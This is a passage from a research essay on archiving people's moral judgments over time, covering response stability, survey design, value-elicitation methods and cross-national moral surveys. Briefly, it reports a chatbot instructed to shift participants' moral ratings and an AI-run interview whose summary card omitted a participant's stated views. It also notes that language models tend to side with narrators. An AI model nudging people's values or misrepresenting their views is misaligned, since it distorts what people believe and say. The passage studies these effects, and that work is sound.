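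This is fairly good evidence that most of the changes were not reasoned revisions, but it is less useful for identifying the ones that were. People often misreport why they answered as they did, and a change can last without having good reasons behind it. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot was instructed to change participants' ratings, and the changes lasted at least two weeks.

### Confidence, time, expertise and stake

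A collector could skip the repeat visits if easily recorded signs identified stable judgments, but the evidence on response time is discouraging. In the experiment with 52 people, discarding every answer given in under nine seconds left average stability at 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers. In the controversial cases, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer than the others, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. A slow answer often means that the person finds the case hard. Response times are still useful for catching people who answer faster than anyone could read.

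Confidence is less well studied. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not measure it and recommend that future studies do. Some indirect evidence comes from professional philosophers, who might be expected to have firm, well-examined views on standard moral puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and comparison groups pairs of scenarios in different orders. In one pair, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one scenario, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, and in the other, they can push one person into its path. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts equivalent if they read about the push first. Order affected the philosophers about as much as the comparison groups, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

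In the follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection or expertise reduces the effects of order and wording. They studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were described differently. This did not reduce either effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or expertise in it, were no less affected.

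Fifteen seconds is little time for reflection, so the experiment is little guide to what a week of reading or a long discussion would do. It does show that a collector shouldn't accept people's own word that their view is settled. Repeated asking can also miss order effects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave each person the dilemmas in the same order both times, so an answer that depended on the order could have come out the same in both rounds and counted as stable. A collector should change the order and the wording between rounds and record both. On wording, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot accurately show how far it sways moral judgments, and that researchers also need to show the same people both versions.

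Nobody in the kidney studies had an obvious stake in the outcome, which is what Rawls wanted. Boerstler and colleagues warn that the judgments of doctors or kidney patients might be more or less stable, and for different reasons. Someone on dialysis has an interest in the rules, but she also knows things about waiting for a kidney that the other participants don't, so it would be a mistake to leave her out. An archive can record her stake and let later researchers decide how much it matters.

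### Stability and stubbornness

People also give the same answer twice out of habit, or because they refuse to think about the question. A man who always denies the kidney to the heavier drinker will give the same answer every time the patients' drinking differs, even if he never looks at how long either would live. The kidney data give this worry some support, since the people with the most stable answers relied on the fewest facts. When asked how they had decided, they tended to name more facts than their choices reflected.

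A judgment that survives an objection is not necessarily a considered one either. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes people regard as moral tend to hold up under direct challenge. A person may therefore keep her view because she sees it as moral, rather than because she has weighed the objection and found it weak. People working towards reflective equilibrium also expect to give up some judgments, so an archive that kept only unchanging answers would leave out people who had reflected seriously.

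The objection rules out stability as an entry test, but asking repeatedly is still useful. If someone changes sides several times in two weeks without learning anything new, none of those answers alone is good evidence of what she thought that year. If she gives one answer twice, reads a serious objection, and then gives a different answer twice, she has probably revised her view, though perhaps for a bad reason. A stable answer is worth more after reflection than before it, and the archive can distinguish the two only if it records what the person read and when.

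### A workable protocol

A collector could put this into practice with three short sessions, each a week apart:

1. In the first session, participants answer several cases on each topic, rate their confidence, take a short quiz on the relevant facts and state any personal stake. They can answer that neither option is better.
2. A week later, a random half of them read a balanced summary of the facts and the main arguments on each side, and then answer the same cases again. The other half answer first and read the summary afterwards.
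3. After another week, everyone answers the cases once more and says whether they discussed them with anyone, read about them or asked an AI system.

The random split separates the effect of the information from ordinary wavering. Suppose 14% of answers change sides in the group that has not yet read the summary, and 25% in the group that has. The difference of 11 percentage points is an estimate of the net effect of reading the summary, which may also steady some people who would otherwise have wavered. The third session shows which changes lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a more demanding variant, in which people read arguments against their own earlier judgments between rounds. The archive would then need to record exactly which arguments each person saw.

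Three rounds are enough to describe a group, but not to classify individuals. Someone choosing at random between two options gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, and someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time gives the same answer all three times in only 73% of cases. A subsample could answer ten times, as in the kidney studies, to show how much people waver on each question. Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't prove that a person gave them, since an AI agent could store its earlier replies and repeat them.

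The cost is manageable. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, three 22-minute sessions come to $13.20 per person, or $13,200 for a thousand people, before recruitment fees and dropouts. Dropouts may be the bigger problem, since only about a third of the people who passed the attention checks in that study completed three or more sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, whose questionnaire had only six dilemmas in each round, did much better. Of the 288 people they invited to the third round, 262 finished it on time. The archive should also keep the answers of people who drop out, because they may differ from those who stay.

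The archive should also keep every answer from those who finish, each with its date, confidence rating, response time and question order. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two or neither, and they leave the question open because the answer depends on why the person changed. Researchers who use the archive later will face the same choice, and they won't be able to make it if the collector has stored only the final answer or an average.

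## Recording reasons and reflective endorsement

Suppose that in 2026 Anna and Ben both say it is wrong to eat chickens from crowded sheds, and both are sure of it. Anna objects because the birds suffer. Ben objects because he thinks nobody should kill an animal for food when they have other things to eat. In 2045 a company starts selling meat from chickens that cannot feel pain. Anna's reason doesn't apply to this meat, but Ben's still does. A researcher who has only their verdicts from 2026 would have no way to guess that they might now disagree. Asking them repeatedly in 2026 wouldn't have helped, because both could have given the same answer every time.

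Reflective endorsement also requires reasons. People can't examine the grounds for a judgment until they have some idea what those grounds are, and a later reader can't tell how far the examination went unless someone recorded it.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe a method for drawing out people's reasons and putting them in a common format. They call it Moral Graph Elicitation. They designed it to guide the behaviour of AI systems, not to preserve moral views, but an archive could use parts of it. It has four steps:

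1. **Interview.** Each participant picks one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The last asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks about similar choices in the participant's own life, the good that a rule protects, or a person they admire. The aim is to find out what they pay attention to when they choose, leaving out anything that is only a means to something else.
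2. **Values card.** GPT-4 condenses the conversation into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. "Honesty" can produce several different cards, because one person attends to how strong the evidence is and another to how a listener might misread them. Participants can ask for changes. If somebody else's card already means nearly the same thing, they see that card instead of a new one.
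3. **Comparison.** GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the character became wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.
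4. **Graph.** The cards become points in a network. An arrow runs from one card to another if a majority of participants agree that the second is wiser in that context. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, then ranks the cards. A card ranks higher if people judge it wiser than cards that themselves rank high.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop of circular judgments. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking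 by direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. But this is one value in one scenario, and it appeared in only 22% of the 60 conversations with people in that group.

The evidence about wisdom is weaker than the graph suggests. With three stories each, 500 people can make at most 1,500 judgments, or 15 per arrow. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each move would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to show other participants a story that runs in the opposite direction. The paper also reports that 89% of participants said their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Its appendix treats this as endorsement of the winning value ahead of their own, but people can accept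 a result as fair without changing their minds.

The chatbot's influence is clearest in a transcript that the paper prints in full. A participant began by writing that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After asking several questions about her past, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card was personal to her and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it stood. She said no. When it asked again in slightly different words, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. The printed card contains neither her restriction nor her view that abortion is murder.

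A milder card may be what the designers need for an AI system that people of many faiths will use. In an archive, leaving out the woman's view of abortion would be a serious loss, because a later researcher would want to know that first. The question was also about how ChatGPT should reply, not whether abortion is wrong. A collector could still borrow the good interview questions, but should get a written answer before the chatbot says anything, and keep the whole transcript along with the model's version and instructions.

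### Reasons people give each other

People also explain their moral verdicts when nobody is interviewing them. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, users describe a conflict from their own lives, and strangers tell them whether they were in the wrong and why. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from posts made between July and December 2024. They wanted to compare people with language models, which may have memorised parts of Reddit and tend to side with the narrator. So they had GPT-4o-mini retell each of 22,451 posts in neutral terms, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never flagged as resembling the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts with free-text rationales, about 32 for each dilemma. The paper reports that 63% of the verdicts went against the narrator and 27% in favour, but these figures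 can't both be right, because the researchers kept only two kinds of verdict and the shares should add up to 100%.

To compare the rationales, Russo and colleagues used a model called Value Kaleidoscope to list the values each expressed. It produced 3,783 different phrases, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software sorted the phrases into 73 clusters by meaning, but the clusters overlapped badly, so GPT-4o-mini relabelled and rearranged them. Five research assistants then revised the result, and four of the five arrived at the same 60 values. The final list separates care from compassion and welfare from well-being, so the figure for any single value depends on fine distinctions. If an archive keeps the original words, later researchers can sort them differently.

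People's rationales drew on a wider range of values than the language models' did, at every level of agreement among commenters. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values in the models' rationales, compared with 35.2% in the human ones, and autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% and 5.5%, respectively. Where more than 90% of commenters agreed, the models' verdicts were close to theirs, so someone who saw only the verdicts might have thought that the models judged much as people do.

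The rationales also helped to predict verdicts. When the researchers gave the models sets of values drawn from those people had cited on similar topics, the gap between the human and AI shares of favourable verdicts in the most contested dilemmas fell from 31 percentage points to 5. The specific values probably contributed to this, beyond making the models' answers more varied, because sets drawn in the same way from six broad moral categories, such as loyalty and fairness, brought no improvement.

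The dataset has gaps as a record of moral opinion in 2024. The commenters are English speakers who choose to judge strangers in public, and some of their replies may be AI-written. They also judged the original posts, whereas the dataset's users read GPT-4o-mini's retellings. In a test with 100 people, readers of the two versions mostly agreed about the basic facts (86% to 92%), but tone and small details can also affect a moral verdict.

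### Diaries and long interviews

Two older approaches give people much more room to explain themselves. The British organisation Mass Observation began in 1937 to create an "anthropology of ourselves". According to Mass Observation's *The Archive*, the organisation recruited volunteers to keep diaries and answer open-ended questionnaires, which it calls directives. The original work ended in the early 1950s, but a new project started in 1981 and still sends volunteers directives three times a year. Mass Observation's *New Observer handbook* (2025) asks them not to enclose newspaper clippings, because other archives probably keep those and the project wants the writers' own opinions.

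Researchers cite each reply by the writer's number and the date of the directive, so it should be possible to follow one anonymous writer over many years. The writers are volunteers recruited through newspapers, radio and television, according to the University of Sussex's *Mass-Observation Archive 1981*. Their replies can therefore show how some people reasoned, but not how common that reasoning was.

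Anyone can read the material free of charge at The Keep, the archive centre in Brighton that houses it. According to Mass Observation's *Visiting and Accessing the Archive*, researchers can get directives from after 2009 remotely, but the main online databases require a subscription. Under the privacy rules set out in Sheridan's *MO Terms Conditions* (2010), researchers must sign an access form, can see only basic biographical details, and must protect the writers' identities in anything they publish.

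Unlike Mass Observation, the American Voices Project interviewed a random sample. It held more than 2,700 interviews across the United States between 2019 and 2022. It selected census tracts, then smaller neighbourhoods within them, then addresses, and oversampled low-income households. Interviewers began with "tell me the story of your life" and went on to work, health, politics and sources of meaning. Participants received $60 to $145. The recordings average 2.2 hours each and total nearly 6,000 hours. Even with payment and home visits, the in-person phase produced only 1,564 interviews from 4,208 addresses, and the people who refused may think differently from those who agreed.

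Long interviews can reveal differences in how people understand the same event. Russell Sage Foundation's *Building an Open Qualitative Science* (2024) reports that, in interviews about the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, liberal White respondents mostly talked about personal growth and recognising their own privilege, while Black respondents saw the protests as a mandate for concrete reform. A poll that asked only whether people supported the protests could have put both groups on the same side. Long interviews can also bring up unprompted topics. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Journal Contributors Discuss Their Findings from American Voices Project Interviews*, the sociologist Corey Abramson reports that pain was a widespread theme in more than 1,500 of the interviews, although the interviewers had no direct question about it.

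The transcripts are harder to access than Mass Observation's papers. Researchers apply with a specific project, and the review can take several months. The American Voices Project's *A novel qualitative data platform* explains that approved researchers read de-identified transcripts on a secure server and their findings go through a privacy check before publication. Even so, about 250 researchers have used the interviews. David Grusky, one of the project's founders, says that conventional interview data are "typically destroyed after a single use". Reuse requires the right permission from participants, which a later section covers.

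Neither project asks everyone for a verdict on the same set of moral cases, so an archive could not simply copy them. A practical compromise would be to ask a large random sample of people the same short set of questions and interview some of them at length.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Moral psychologists have raised the serious objection that people often invent their reasons after reaching a verdict. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed students about a story in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Students who condemned this often mentioned dangers that the story had ruled out, such as having children with genetic disorders. When the interviewer pointed this out, many gave up the reason but kept the verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong.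 Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that moral reasoning is usually more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge looking for the truth.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed the evidence in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many people did not believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm, and someone who thinks harm is likely has a good reason to object. After they accounted for this and for people who appealed to social norms, they found hardly anyone who condemned the act without a reason. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a principle does not show that a judgment rests on it, and that many people who cited harm did not apply the principle consistently.

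The dispute is mainly about how common dumbfounding is, which remains unsettled. Harmless incest is also an odd test case, and people may have better reasons ready for questions they have argued about before, such as whether to eat meat. But the general worry doesn't depend on this story, since people's explanations didn't fully match their choices in the kidney study either. An archive should therefore not present stated reasons as the causes of people's verdicts.

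Stated reasons are still worth recording. If Anna says that suffering is what makes eating these chickens wrong, a collector can test that reason on the spot by asking her about the chickens that feel no pain. If she condemns eating those too, her stated reason was incomplete, and the archive will contain the evidence. Stated reasons also show which arguments people in a given year expected others to accept. If many people in 2026 defend eating chicken by claiming that the birds barely feel pain, a researcher in 2045 who knows more about chickens can work out how much of the defence still holds, whether or not that claim was what first persuaded anyone.

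The objection applies less to reflective endorsement, which doesn't depend on how people first came to hold a judgment. A collector should still accept "I can't explain it, but I think it's wrong" as an answer, because people who feel they must give a reason are more likely to make one up.

### One complete record

The table below shows what a full record on a single question might look like. The participant is invented.

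| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Many chickens raised for meat spend their lives in crowded indoor sheds. Is it morally wrong to eat meat from these chickens if you can easily afford other food?" (Options: wrong; not wrong; I can't decide; I don't know enough to say) |
| Language | English for both question and answers; no translation |
| Verdict | Wrong, both before and after giving reasons |
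| Confidence | 70 out of 100 |
| Reasons | "The birds can hardly move, and I think they suffer most of the time. All I get out of it is a cheap dinner." |
| Principle | "You shouldn't make an animal suffer badly for a small benefit." |
| Strongest objection considered | "If I stop buying it, the farm won't raise one chicken fewer. That may be true, but I still don't want to pay for it." |
| What would change her mind | "Good evidence that they don't suffer, or finding out that the alternatives are worse for animals." |
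| Whose judgment she would defer to | "Vets and people who have worked in the sheds, on whether the birds suffer. Nobody, on whether it matters." |
| How her view ought to change | "Because I learned something or heard a better argument, not because of adverts or because all my friends eat it." |
| Whether she wants her future self bound | "No. I'd like her to read this before she decides, but it's her decision." |
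| AI use | Asked a chatbot in August how long these chickens live; did not use AI for these answers |
| Date | 5 October 2026 |

The record separates a person's judgments about a case, about a principle and about how her views ought to change. Any of them can change without the others. For example, she might condemn chicken farms because she thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer. If she learned that the birds don't suffer, she would probably drop her verdict on the farms and keep the principle. She might also give up the principle and still condemn the farms for polluting rivers. A single question about "her view on eating chicken" wouldn't show which judgment had changed.

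Her answer about how views ought to change is the least familiar of the three, and it would be especially useful for studying value drift. Suppose she eats chicken without qualms in 2040. That change meets the standard she gave in 2026 if she changed her mind after reading new research on the birds, but not if she did so because an advertising campaign made the question seem silly. Because the standard is her own, nobody has to decide for her which changes count as progress. It could still be a bad standard, and she may have revised it by 2040.

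She lets her later self decide whether to follow her earlier or later preference, a question that Keswani and colleagues left open. Someone who fears manipulation might instead ask that a new view count only if they still hold it after rereading the old one.

The collector should record each participant's verdict before asking for reasons, since having to explain an answer may change it, as possibly happened in Rethink Priorities' slaughterhouse survey. Participants should then name the strongest objection they know before the collector shows everyone the same prepared one. Their own choice shows how far they had already thought about the question, and the prepared objection makes their responses comparable. If someone has never faced a serious objection, the archive has a verdict with reasons but no evidence of reflective endorsement. The collector should also ask what participants did with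 AI rather than whether it influenced them, because people are poor judges of that influence.

Few people would fill in thirteen fields for every moral question of the day. A collector could ask each participant for the full record on one question, chosen at random, and only a verdict and a confidence rating on the rest.

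## What moral surveys and cross-cultural studies preserve

No real year's records are as full as those of the invented year above. The dated moral judgments that survive in large numbers are mostly answers to closed survey questions, often just a number from 1 to 10 beside the word "abortion" or "divorce". They are valuable because they come from large samples and because pollsters have repeated some of the questions for forty or fifty years, a history that a new archive cannot reproduce.

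### Repeated surveys

Five survey programmes supply most of this material.

| Survey | Moral questions since | Countries | Sampling | Answers offered | Data access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1981 | About 120 so far | Random or quota samples, mostly face to face | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) | Free |
| European Values Study | 1981 | Europe | Random samples | Same scale | Free, through the German archive GESIS |
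| General Social Survey | 1972 | United States | Random sample of households | Four, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all" | Free |
| Gallup, Values and Beliefs | 2001 | United States | Random telephone numbers | "Morally acceptable" or "morally wrong" | Summary tables free; individual answers mainly by subscription |
| Pew Research Center, Global Attitudes | 2013 | 25 in 2025 | National samples by phone, online or face to face | "Morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" or "not a moral issue" | Summary tables free; individual answers free after a delay |

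The World Values Survey is a network of national research teams that use a common questionnaire. It grew out of the European Values Study, and the two still share many questions. Interviewers read out a list of actions and ask whether each "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". The seventh wave's list had 19 actions, including cheating on taxes, taking a bribe, abortion, euthanasia and a man beating his wife.

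Sampling differs between countries. According to the World Values Survey (WVS) entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), some teams draw a fully random sample and may not replace people who refuse. Others use quotas, seeking a set number of people of each age and sex. WVS Indonesia, one of the national partners, says that teams aim to keep the core questionnaire's concepts equivalent when they translate it.

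The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, with India added in 2023. The European Values Study reports that the file combining this wave with its own 2017 study covers 102 surveys and more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. Its *Collaboration with WVS* lists five updates since the file's release in November 2020, so citations should include the version.

The World Values Survey launched its eighth wave in January 2024 and describes it on its website as ongoing. Its news list labels the wave "2024-2026" and includes no release of the new data. The wave will probably finish after 2026. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, expects completion by the end of 2028 (*Tracking the Pulse of the People*). In Europe, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study agreed to collect their data jointly, under a cooperation agreement published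 by the European Values Study (2023). The first country started only in December 2025, and others are scheduled for 2026 and 2027 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*, 2025).

Almost all of the seventh wave predates ChatGPT, and all of the eighth comes after it. But interviewers for the eighth wave finished in South Africa in December 2024, while some Europeans will not answer until 2027, perhaps after three more years of talking to chatbots. Researchers who study AI's influence should therefore sort the answers by interview date rather than by wave.

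Most countries interview new people each time, so the data show how a population changed but not who changed their mind. The Netherlands is an exception, because the Dutch project that Boukes describes in *World Value Survey* includes a panel designed to compare the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

The General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago, has the longest American series. Respondents rate sex before marriage, extramarital sex and sex between two adults of the same sex as "always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all". Roughly seven in ten Americans called same-sex relations always wrong in 1973. The share rose to about three quarters around 1990 and fell to roughly a third by 2018. Someone who had only the figures for 1973 and 1990 would think opinion was hardening. The survey's abortion questions are mainly about when it should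 be legal, which is a different judgment from whether it is wrong.

Gallup separates moral judgments from views about the law. Its interviewers tell people to answer "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal", and then ask about each practice in random order. The instruction is useful because in Gallup's May 2026 poll (Gallup, 2026), 41% called abortion morally wrong but only 17% wanted it illegal in all circumstances. Even if everyone without an opinion on the law also thought abortion wrong, about a fifth of adults would still consider it wrong without wanting a complete ban.

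Pew's survey covers fewer countries than the World Values Survey but collects its data much faster. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and surveyed Americans separately between March and May. Pew asked about nine behaviours: extramarital affairs, marijuana, gambling, pornography, abortion, homosexuality, alcohol, divorce and contraceptives. It interviewed people by phone in thirteen countries and face to face in ten, while Australians and most Americans answered online.

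### What the latest results show

In Pew's survey, countries differ most on homosexuality, which 5% of Germans and Swedes but 96% of Nigerians consider morally unacceptable. Disapproval of affairs is the most consistent, with a median of 77% across the countries and at least half in every one. Evans and colleagues could compare some answers from 22 countries with those from 2013, and in half of these countries, fewer people now condemn divorce. The share fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya, but in India, which has more than a billion people, it rose from 53% to 65%, mostly because of a change among women.

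In the United States, by contrast, Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports recent significant falls in acceptance, of six to nine percentage points within a year, for five of its 20 practices: birth control, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between teenagers and cloning animals. Birth control, at 83%, is still the most widely accepted practice on the list.

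About 750 people answered each question, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points. For a practice that around half the public accepts, the margin on a change between two polls is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The margin is smaller for practices that nearly everyone accepts or rejects. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to look significant by chance. Five did, but the same people answered many of the questions, so a slightly more conservative sample could have pushed several results down together. The 2027 poll will be a better guide to whether opinion has moved.

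The party figures need even more caution. Acceptance of divorce fell 14 points among independents and rose 12 among Republicans in one year. Each group had a few hundred respondents at most, and it is hard to think of anything that would have pushed them so far in opposite directions.

Longer series are more informative. The share of Americans who find abortion morally acceptable was 42% in 2001, 36% in 2009, 54% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. A general question about morals is much less informative. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought the country's moral values were getting worse was 81% in 2024, 66% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. In 2026, Democrats (87%) were more likely to say so than Republicans (67%). Views of particular practices rarely change that quickly, so answers to the general question probably reflect a good deal of political mood.

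Pew has also asked Americans whether eating meat is wrong, the question that the researcher of 2045 could not answer for 2021. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 96% of those surveyed in March 2025 considered eating meat either morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Only 7% of adults under 30 and 2% of those over 65 called it wrong. Most of the people whom Ladak and Anthis found uneasy about animal farming in 2021 therefore probably had no moral objection to eating meat as such. The question did not specify how farmers raised the animals, though, and people might answer differently about chickens from crowded sheds.

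### How answer options change the record

Pew and Gallup both asked Americans about abortion and homosexuality in spring 2025. Their wording differed slightly, since Gallup asks about "gay or lesbian relations", but their answer options differed more. Pew listed "not a moral issue" as an option, while Gallup recorded that answer only when people volunteered it.

| Spring 2025, US adults | Acceptable | Not a moral issue | Wrong | Depends |
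|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, Pew | 21% | 31% | 47% | Not recorded |
| Abortion, Gallup | 49% | Under 0.5% | 40% | 8% |
| Homosexuality, Pew | 23% | 37% | 39% | Not recorded |
| Gay or lesbian relations, Gallup | 64% | 1% | 33% | Under 0.5% |

Americans look far less accepting in Pew's survey when we compare only the first column, but most of the gap disappears when we add Pew's first two columns together (52% against 49% on abortion, and 60% against 64% on homosexuality). Most people who would choose "not a moral issue" seem to say "acceptable" when they don't get that option. The remaining differences could come from wording, chance, or answering on a screen instead of to an interviewer.

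The extra option records a real distinction. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 94% of Germans and 91% of Dutch people have no moral objection to homosexuality. In Germany, 56% call it acceptable and 38% say it isn't a moral issue, while the Dutch figures are 71% and 20%. Respondents in both countries answered by phone, so the interview method doesn't explain the difference, although translation might. On the World Values Survey's scale, a Dutch woman who has thought about homosexuality and approves of it may choose 10. A German man who thinks morality has nothing to do with it may also choose 10, because the scale has no option for his view. Or he may choose 5 or refuse to answer, since asking whether something "can be justified" suggests that it needs a justification.

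The World Values Survey's ten-point scale separates people who think abortion is never justifiable from those who put it at 3 or 4, whereas Pew would probably record both groups as finding it unacceptable. Small shifts in strength of feeling can therefore show up in the survey years before anyone moves from one of Pew's categories to another.

Some people's views don't fit any of the printed options. In Pew's survey, 20% of Poles and 26% of Israelis volunteered that abortion depends on the situation, as did 38% of Muslims in Israel. Pew had no such category for Americans and Australians, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the 47% of Americans and the 32% of Poles who object to abortion reflects different moral views. Pew also used the word "wrong" for Americans and "unacceptable" for everyone else.

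Archive builders could avoid most of these problems by asking two short questions. They would first ask whether the person sees a moral question at all. If so, they would ask for a verdict on a scale, with "it depends" as a separate answer.

### Studies designed to compare moral thinking

Pollsters ask about practices one at a time. In several projects, researchers have instead looked for the broader concerns behind people's answers, or for the features of a case that sway them.

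Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, published the first large version of his value survey in 1992, using samples from 20 countries, mainly of teachers and students. Respondents rated 56 items, such as "social justice" and "wealth", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The items fell into ten groups of values that form a rough circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as helping others and gaining power over them, tend to conflict. In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in most countries ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) near the top and power near the bottom.

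The European Social Survey has used a shorter version of Schwartz's questionnaire with random samples since 2002, which makes it the better historical record, but it measures values, not judgments about particular cases.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 measures something closer to moral judgment. Mohammad Atari, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published it in 2023 to replace an earlier questionnaire developed mostly in the United States. People rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, for example that they think the hardest workers should end up with the most money. The statements cover six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward that matches contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. The main change was splitting the old fairness category into equality and proportionality, because people who cared about one often didn't care about the other.

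The team tested the questionnaire on 3,902 people from 19 populations, or about 205 from each. Those samples are large enough to check whether the statements group together as expected, but too small to describe a country reliably. An archive could easily add the 36 statements to its own questionnaire. The answers would show what a respondent tends to care about, which would help later researchers interpret her judgments on particular cases.

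*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, describes a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session has 13 dilemmas with two possible outcomes, which can differ in whether people or animals die, how many die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

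The visitors chose to take part, and those who gave details about themselves were disproportionately young, educated men. Collecting forty million answers makes chance error tiny but does not reduce this bias. A random sample of a thousand people would be a better guide to what people in a country think.

The site also forced a choice. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people a third option, that the car should treat the two sides equally, and most people chose it when the sides differed in characteristics such as sex or social status. A historian who read the original data literally would conclude that the public of 2016 and 2017 wanted to rank human lives, when many of them may not have. The data are still useful for studying how the features of a case affect choices, because the website varied those features at random and Awad's team made the data public.

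The PhilPapers survey of philosophers has run twice. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 did. In 2020 they invited 7,685 and asked up to 100 questions. The survey gives respondents far more options than most public polls do. They can accept a view, lean towards it, or say that the question is too unclear, that there is no fact of the matter, or that they don't know enough to answer.

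The 2009 and 2020 surveys of philosophers are hard to compare directly. About 18% favoured virtue ethics, which bases morality on good character, in 2009, and 37% did in 2020. But respondents in 2020 could endorse several theories and were counted under each, and only about a quarter endorsed virtue ethics alone. The 2020 survey also went to a much broader group of philosophers, so Bourget and Chalmers used matched groups for their comparison over time. The survey is the best dated record of what one well-informed profession thought, but it contains no arguments and doesn't represent the public's views.

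### Measurement invariance

Comparing countries is safe only if the questions work in the same way in each. Measurement invariance is the property that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way across groups or times. Researchers usually test it with a simple model of how an attitude produces an answer:

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + random error

Here *a* is the answer we would expect from someone whose attitude is zero, and *b* is how much that answer changes when the attitude increases by one unit.

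Suppose people in two towns are equally accepting of personal choice in family life, with an average attitude of 4. Both towns answer ten-point questions about divorce, abortion and sex before marriage, and the average answer to each question is *a* + *b* × the average attitude. In the first town, *a* and *b* are both 1 for every question, so each average answer is 5. The second town has the same values except on divorce, where the local word also suggests abandoning one's children. This lowers *a* to −1 and the average answer to 3. Across the three questions, the first town averages 5 and the second 4.3, so a researcher would wrongly report that the second town is less accepting.

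Researchers test for three levels of invariance. Configural invariance, the weakest, requires only that the same questions belong together in both towns. Metric invariance also requires the same *b*, so that a one-step change in attitude has the same effect on answers in both. Scalar invariance, which researchers need to compare averages, requires the same *a* as well. The invented towns have the first two but not the third. A test would detect this because the second town's answers about divorce are lower than its answers to the other two questions would predict.

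The same test can miss a more basic fault. Suppose the second town's survey translates "justifiable" with a word closer to "excusable", which raises all three answers by one point. The town's average would be higher because of the translation, but its answers would look exactly like those from a town that really is more accepting. Researchers couldn't tell the two apart from statistics on these three questions alone, but they could by interviewing people about what they took the word to mean. An archive should therefore keep every translation and any notes from testing it.

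### The dispute over emancipative values

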